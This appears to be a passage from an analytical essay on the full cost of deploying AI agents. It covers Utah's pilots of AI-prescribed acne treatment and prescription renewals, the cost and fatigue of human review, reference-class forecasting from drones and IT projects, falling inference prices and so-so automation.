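Patients pay $4.99 a month. At the assumed prices, covering the reviews in stage 1 would take five months of payments, but covering the sample in stage 3 would take only one. Even $20 is probably much less than a visit to a dermatologist, because the reviewing physicians receive a completed questionnaire, photographs and a proposed treatment. So the service could be cheaper than an ordinary appointment even with full checking, but it probably couldn't charge $4.99 a month.

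Other labor will remain in stage 3. Patients can message a physician at any time at no extra charge. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said that patients who don't improve or who need more than a cream or gel move to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Stage 1 lasts at least four weeks and stage 2 at least eight, so stage 3 can't begin before late December 2026.

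These tests cover so few patients that their results are imprecise. If the AI agreed with physicians in 95 of 100 cases, its true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 90 percent. If none of the first 600 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as one in 200, by the rule of three. That limit may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be far too high for blood thinners. Fadul said the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which is much more evidence if those cases resemble the patients who sign up.

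Physicians sometimes disagree with each other, so an AI that disagrees with a physician isn't necessarily wrong. Two physicians independently review each case in stage 1, so Utah could measure how often they disagree and use that as the standard for the AI, which would be fairer than a fixed 95 percent.

The state also tries to make the company pay for its mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months, bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. In Catalini and colleagues' model, this kind of rule gives a company a reason to keep checking after the state stops requiring it.

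An earlier Utah pilot suggests that full review may last longer than companies would like. Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for $4 each, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. After about three months, physicians still had to authorize every renewal. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

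Accounts of that pilot differ on how much review it requires. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, writes that physicians review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Dinsmore, a law firm, describes the first phase as 250 renewals for each class of drug. With 20 classes, that would mean 5,000 advance reviews, which would cost $50,000 at $10 each.

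The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to the renewal pilot. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who miss this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) defended the pilot on the grounds that it runs in phases and review becomes lighter only after the AI has proved safe.

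The two sides are partly comparing the AI with different things. The board describes how clinicians should handle refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), in considering whether the AI should need a patient's existing health record, compares the pilot with the information routinely used to decide renewals across the US. If clinicians often approve refills with little individual review, the AI has an easier standard to meet but replaces less labor. At $200 an hour, a clinician who spends 30 seconds on a refill costs less than $2, so a $4 renewal might save patients time without saving the health system money.

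### Sampling, automating and dropping the checks

Utah's plan reflects the best reply to the problem of checking costs, which is that a company can check less as evidence builds up. Whether it should depends on what each check prevents. Checking a result is worthwhile if:

chance the agent is wrong × chance the checker notices × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a review costs $10, the agent is wrong once in 200 times and a reviewer notices 80 percent of its errors. The review is then worthwhile if an error costs more than $2,500. An error in most acne prescriptions probably costs less than that, so it makes sense to check only a sample. A missed cancer costs far more. The threshold rises as agents improve, and an agent that was wrong once in 20,000 times would need a review only if an error cost more than $250,000.

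Sampling measures how often an agent is wrong, but it does little to stop individual errors. With a 10 percent sample, at least 90 percent of the errors reach the customer. A small sample can also miss a decline in quality. If an agent handles 1,000 prescriptions a month and its error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the expected number of errors in a 10 percent sample rises from one to two, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

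A company can get more from the same number of reviews by choosing the riskiest cases instead of a random sample. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes software that estimates how uncertain another AI system is about whether a scan shows bleeding in the brain, and flags results for the radiologist to examine more closely. This should reduce effort on the easy scans, as long as the AI isn't confidently wrong about the harder ones.

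When one AI system checks another, both may make the same mistake. Catalini and colleagues model this risk with a penalty that makes AI-checked work drift further from what people intended, even as the share of checked work appears to rise. They assume the penalty is large but don't measure it. It is probably small when the second system runs a calculation or tests a program, and larger when two similar models interpret the same medical history.

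Automated checking also needs upkeep. Some experts suggested to KFF Health News that AI could monitor AI, with a person watching both, but they acknowledged that hospitals would have to spend more money.

### Checkers who stop noticing

These calculations assume that people check the thousandth result as effectively as the first. There is good evidence that they don't, and that seeing an AI's answer can make an expert's judgment worse.

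In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
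| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The problem is probably smaller in clinics, because a large share of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong and no patient's health depended on the answers. Radiologists in the MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI than without it, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI makes screening worse. An AI that is usually right can improve results on average while making its own errors harder to catch.

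Less attentive checking quickly reduces the savings in high-stakes work. In the $500 task example, the checker missed one failure in 20, and using the agent saved money as long as a wrong result cost less than about $67,500. If the checker missed one in five, that threshold would fall to about $17,000.

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which an AI agent asks for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. They also cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Theirs is a position paper that draws mostly on other people's studies. Many of those studies concern chatbots or older kinds of automation, and there is still little evidence on agents themselves.

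Better agents could make it harder for reviewers to stay attentive. A reviewer who checks 50 results a day from an agent that is wrong once in 1,000 times will see about one error a month, and may have stopped expecting errors by the time one appears. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, but they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

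A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that doctors can lose skill in this way. Doctors at four centers began using AI that highlights possible growths. They found a precancerous growth in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the decline.

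Employers can address this at modest cost. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognize fatigue and having them practice the work without AI. A company can also plant known errors among the results, as airports add images of weapons to luggage X-rays. If 2 percent of the items are planted, checking costs about 2 percent more, and the company learns what share of errors its reviewers miss. The measurement is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's real ones.

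## How well does the record of unmanned systems predict the cost of AI agents?

Few employers have used AI agents long enough to show what they cost over several years. Drones, uncrewed ships and robotaxis have a longer record, but it helps predict the cost of agents only if agents resemble those machines in the ways that affect cost.

### Forecasting from similar projects

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished between what a planner knows about one project and what is known about how similar projects turned out. They argued that people rely too heavily on what they know about the project itself, even when they know little. This leads to the "planning fallacy", in which planners underestimate time and cost despite having seen earlier plans fail.

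Part of the error comes from overlooking how small risks combine. If ten independent problems could each delay a project, and each has a 7 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one delay is about 52 percent.

The remedy for optimistic estimates is reference-class forecasting, in which the forecaster collects the results of similar past projects, works out how widely they varied, and places the new project among them. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight more years.

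Kahneman and Tversky also allowed for the planner's own knowledge:

forecast = class average + r × (planner's estimate − class average)

Here r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such estimates have predicted past results. Suppose a company expects to install an agent on budget, similar projects overran by 80 percent on average, and r is 0.3. The forecast is a 56 percent overrun.

The answer depends on which projects count as similar to AI agents, and information technology (IT) projects are a candidate as well as unmanned vehicles. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared actual with estimated costs for 4,677 IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022). The median project finished on budget, but the average cost was 1.8 times the estimate because a few projects had very large overruns. Under the curve they fitted, about one in eight projects that reach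 twice their budget go on to reach ten times it. They suggest that one fault can set off others because the parts of an IT system depend on each other.

Connecting an agent to a company's records and payment systems is an IT project, so IT projects are probably a better guide to setup costs than unmanned systems are. But the cost of checking the agent's work would fall under operations and maintenance, which the study of IT projects left out and the record of unmanned systems covers.

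Flyvbjerg warns that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. For new products, Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing percentage overruns instead of absolute costs, because overruns reflect how realistic the planners were. A bank can't predict the price of an AI agent from the price of a Global Hawk, but it may still learn from how the Air Force came to underestimate that price.

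### Why agents could be much cheaper

Buying the vehicle accounts for a little under half of the estimated lifecycle cost per flying hour of an RQ-4 Global Hawk, and about the same share of the cost per mile of Waymo's older robotaxi. Most users of AI agents avoid that cost. They also need no spare parts, which, together with sensors, caused about a third of the Global Hawk's later price growth.

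Each additional drone costs nearly as much as the first, whereas copying an agent requires only more computing. In the model by Banerjee and colleagues, an organization spreads the fixed cost of developing an agent over all its deployments, so the development cost per deployment falls as the agent is used more, but the organization still pays to run it.

Those charges are falling too, although estimates of how fast vary widely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a research institute's reply to Ord, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A score of about 27 percent took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

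*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks prices and sales from 2024 to 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Its results help explain why the estimates differ.

| What stays the same | Change in price per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test | Falls by a factor of 5 to 10 | Gundlach and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| Ability, speed and other features of the model | Falls 71%, a factor of about 3.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
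| The model version | Falls 14%, or rises 11% when weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues |
| Nothing (the average price buyers paid per token) | Falls 17% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Being among the best models available | Rises by a factor of 3 to 18 | Gundlach and colleagues |

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a larger decline, with the price per token for a given performance falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Epoch AI now says this isn't ideal evidence, partly because it doesn't account for reasoning models, which write much longer answers. At the lower end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a factor of 3.2 a year for better algorithms alone, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. That figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues' data, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

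Businesses' bills also show that they are paying less per token. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that two price indexes had fallen 54 and 48 percent from their 2026 peaks by October. Part of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper models, so the indexes don't measure the price of a fixed level of ability.

Falling AI prices are a good reason to give less weight to the record of cost growth in drones. If a company's computing bill were 80 percent higher than it had estimated, a price decline of 71 percent a year would bring the bill down to the estimate in about six months. The Air Force saw no comparable decline in the price of Global Hawk. Falling prices also make new tasks affordable. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a job that costs $50,000 when an agent can first do it would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold each year.

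Buyers have little left to save on computing, though, for work that agents already do cheaply. Epoch AI also cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A buyer who uses agents for high-stakes work might find that the cheaper model matches the old one's benchmark score but fails more often on unusual cases.

Unlike drones, agents can do some of their own upkeep. They already write many of the code changes needed when a provider retires a model, and Claude's proofs for open-source libraries show that AI can take over some kinds of testing. If agents come to do most maintenance and testing, the record of unmanned systems will be badly misleading about the cost of agents. No public study seems to have measured how much of this work agents do now.

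### Why the old problems could return

Projections for unmanned systems and AI agents seem to omit similar costs. The Navy's 2020 plan for uncrewed vessels left out operating costs and much of the digital infrastructure, and the estimate that agents cost 90 to 96 percent less than people left out setup and checking. Planners can look up the price of a vessel or a token, but they have to search for the cost of the people who work with it, and those who focus on the product have little reason to do so.

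Drones moved work from the cockpit to maintenance and analysis centers, and agents similarly move it from doing a task to reviewing it. Catalini and colleagues expect some of the reviewing to be permanent. They treat alignment, or keeping an AI system's behavior in line with what people intend, as ongoing maintenance rather than something a developer finishes before release. In their model, a fixed amount of human oversight is enough only while the gap between what agents can do and what people can check stays below a certain size. This result is theoretical, and the amount of oversight real agents will need is unknown.

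Cheap output could raise total spending, as it did when the Air Force bought far more surveillance than crewed aircraft had ever provided. The recent evidence on agents is mixed. Phillips reports that in August and September 2026 businesses used more tokens but spent no more on them, the first time this had happened in data from the payments company Ramp. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the top-spending 1 percent of firms cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August, to about $7,200 a month. So a growing computing bill isn't inevitable. But if token use keeps rising, there will be more output to check, and Ramp's figures don't include the cost of checking it.

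The short life of each AI model version, like the early retirement of a drone, can leave less time to recover upfront costs. Early retirement removed most of Global Hawk Block 30's lifecycle saving because the Air Force had spread the purchase price over too few hours. Agents have no purchase price, but their users do pay for setup. Zhang and colleagues found that developers announce a version's retirement at about 11 months and stop serving it after a median of 16. A leading version loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from competitors.

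The developer bears that loss of revenue. Customers can keep using the old version, which works as well as before, until the provider withdraws it. But existing versions rarely get cheaper, so customers usually have to switch to benefit from the falling price of ability, and each time they have to test the new version on their own work.

Suppose the check costs $20,000 (an invented figure) and the company switches only when it has to, every 16 months. An office with 500 tasks a year would pay $30 a task, more than the $22.40 that the agent in the freelancer study saved. A company with a million tasks a year would pay 1.5 cents. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect large buyers to recover the cost of switching within weeks and some small buyers never to. Their data come mostly from software developers who can change models easily, so large companies with carefully tested systems probably switch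 less often than those developers do.

It is harder to say whether high-stakes buyers will insist on as much proof as armed forces and regulators have required of machines. Utah required formal tests before it would relax physicians' review of AI prescriptions. Yet about four in ten US hospitals in the 2024 sample did not monitor their AI tools after introducing them. Testing costs could be low because agents are easy to test, or because buyers require little proof.

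### So-so automation

An agent can be cheap enough to replace a person without saving much. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they displace workers but barely raise productivity. Suppose a person costs $100 per task. An agent that costs $95, including checking, can replace that person but saves the company only $5. An agent that costs $20 displaces the same worker but frees $80 for lower prices, higher profits or new hiring.

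The decision to automate is therefore a poor guide to the size of the saving. It is also a poor guide to the effect on employment, because new tasks can raise the demand for labor elsewhere, as Banerjee and colleagues note in summarizing this research. Some automated container ports seem to be so-so automation, since they employ fewer dockworkers but have reduced the cost per container little or not at all. Driverless trains in the Pilbara probably aren't, because they also removed stops and long drives to change crews. Whether AI agents are so-so automation depends largely on how much checking their work needs.

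Economists disagree about how much such savings would affect a whole economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.7 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI could profitably do within that time, about 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. He based that saving on experiments with early chatbots and similar tools, in which labor costs fell by an average of 27 percent. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts, and whose failures cost nothing to recognize, saves 47 percent. Using that figure instead of 27 percent raises the estimate to only about 1.1 percent.

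Economists who expect large gains mostly assume that AI will take on far more of the work. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used other estimates of AI's reach and savings in Acemoglu's framework and got a median gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years. Agents have improved greatly since Acemoglu chose his inputs, so his estimate of 4.6 percent for AI's share of the work now looks too low. The cost of checking still limits how far that share can rise in high-stakes work.

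### Which cases become public

Finding past projects with valid data is the hardest and slowest part of reference-class forecasting, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The main difficulty with the record of unmanned systems is bias in which cases get published. GAO's detailed figures on growth in running costs cover only systems whose estimates had already crossed a legal threshold. The best results for mines and customer service come from Rio Tinto, Klarna and Salesforce, which all benefit from good publicity.

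Accurate reports can mislead when the projects they cover aren't representative. Suppose that 50 of 100 automation projects save money and 50 lose it. Auditors examine 20 of the losers and five of the winners, while suppliers publicize 24 winners and one loser. Someone who reads only the audits will conclude that 80 percent of projects lose money, and someone who reads only the suppliers' reports will conclude that 96 percent save money. Combining the two sets of reports doesn't reliably help, because the result depends on how many each side publishes.

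The IT data have a similar weakness. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for their records, and only 29 agreed. The researchers expect that firms willing to share had better results than the rest, and they had no final figures for canceled projects. They obtained US government records through freedom of information requests, which gave agencies less choice about sharing. Public projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average, compared with 1.4 times for private ones. Selection could explain some of that gap, but public projects may also overrun more.

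These problems affect some comparisons less than others. CBO studied whole fleets of aircraft, and federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes. GAO's comparison of Gray Eagle with crewed systems is also fairer than its totals make it look, because every system in it had crossed the same threshold. Agents do not yet have anything like a fleet-wide record. Companies seldom announce trials they dropped, so public accounts probably make agents look better than they are, except where an embarrassing failure made the news.

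### Machines and agents, term by term

The table lists the terms of the net saving formula, with computing added to the purchase cost. "Higher" and "lower" describe AI agents compared with unmanned machines, with both measured relative to the cost of the person replaced.

| Term | For AI agents | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost avoided | Unknown | Drones and OpenAI's agents both did a lot of work that nobody would have hired people to do. |
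| Purchase, setup and computing | Lower | There is no vehicle to buy, and the price of a given ability is falling. Setup can still outweigh the saving for a small user. |
| Remaining labor | Higher in high-stakes work | Waymo's remote staff answer occasional questions, but a reviewer may have to read every result. Sampling would reduce the difference. |
| Physical maintenance | Lower | The user has no parts to replace, and the provider includes the upkeep of its computers in the token price. |
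| Software upkeep | Higher for small users, unknown for large ones | Providers withdraw versions after about 16 months, and each customer must check the replacement. Heavy use spreads that cost, and agents may do more of the work themselves. |
| Testing | Unknown | Each trial is cheap, but rare failures still take many trials to rule out, and a new version weakens the earlier evidence. Nobody has published how much proof high-stakes buyers demand. |
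| Extra failure losses | Unknown | Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, while Knight Capital's trading software lost far more than one trader's mistake would have. For agents, no public count compares failures with the number of tasks completed. |
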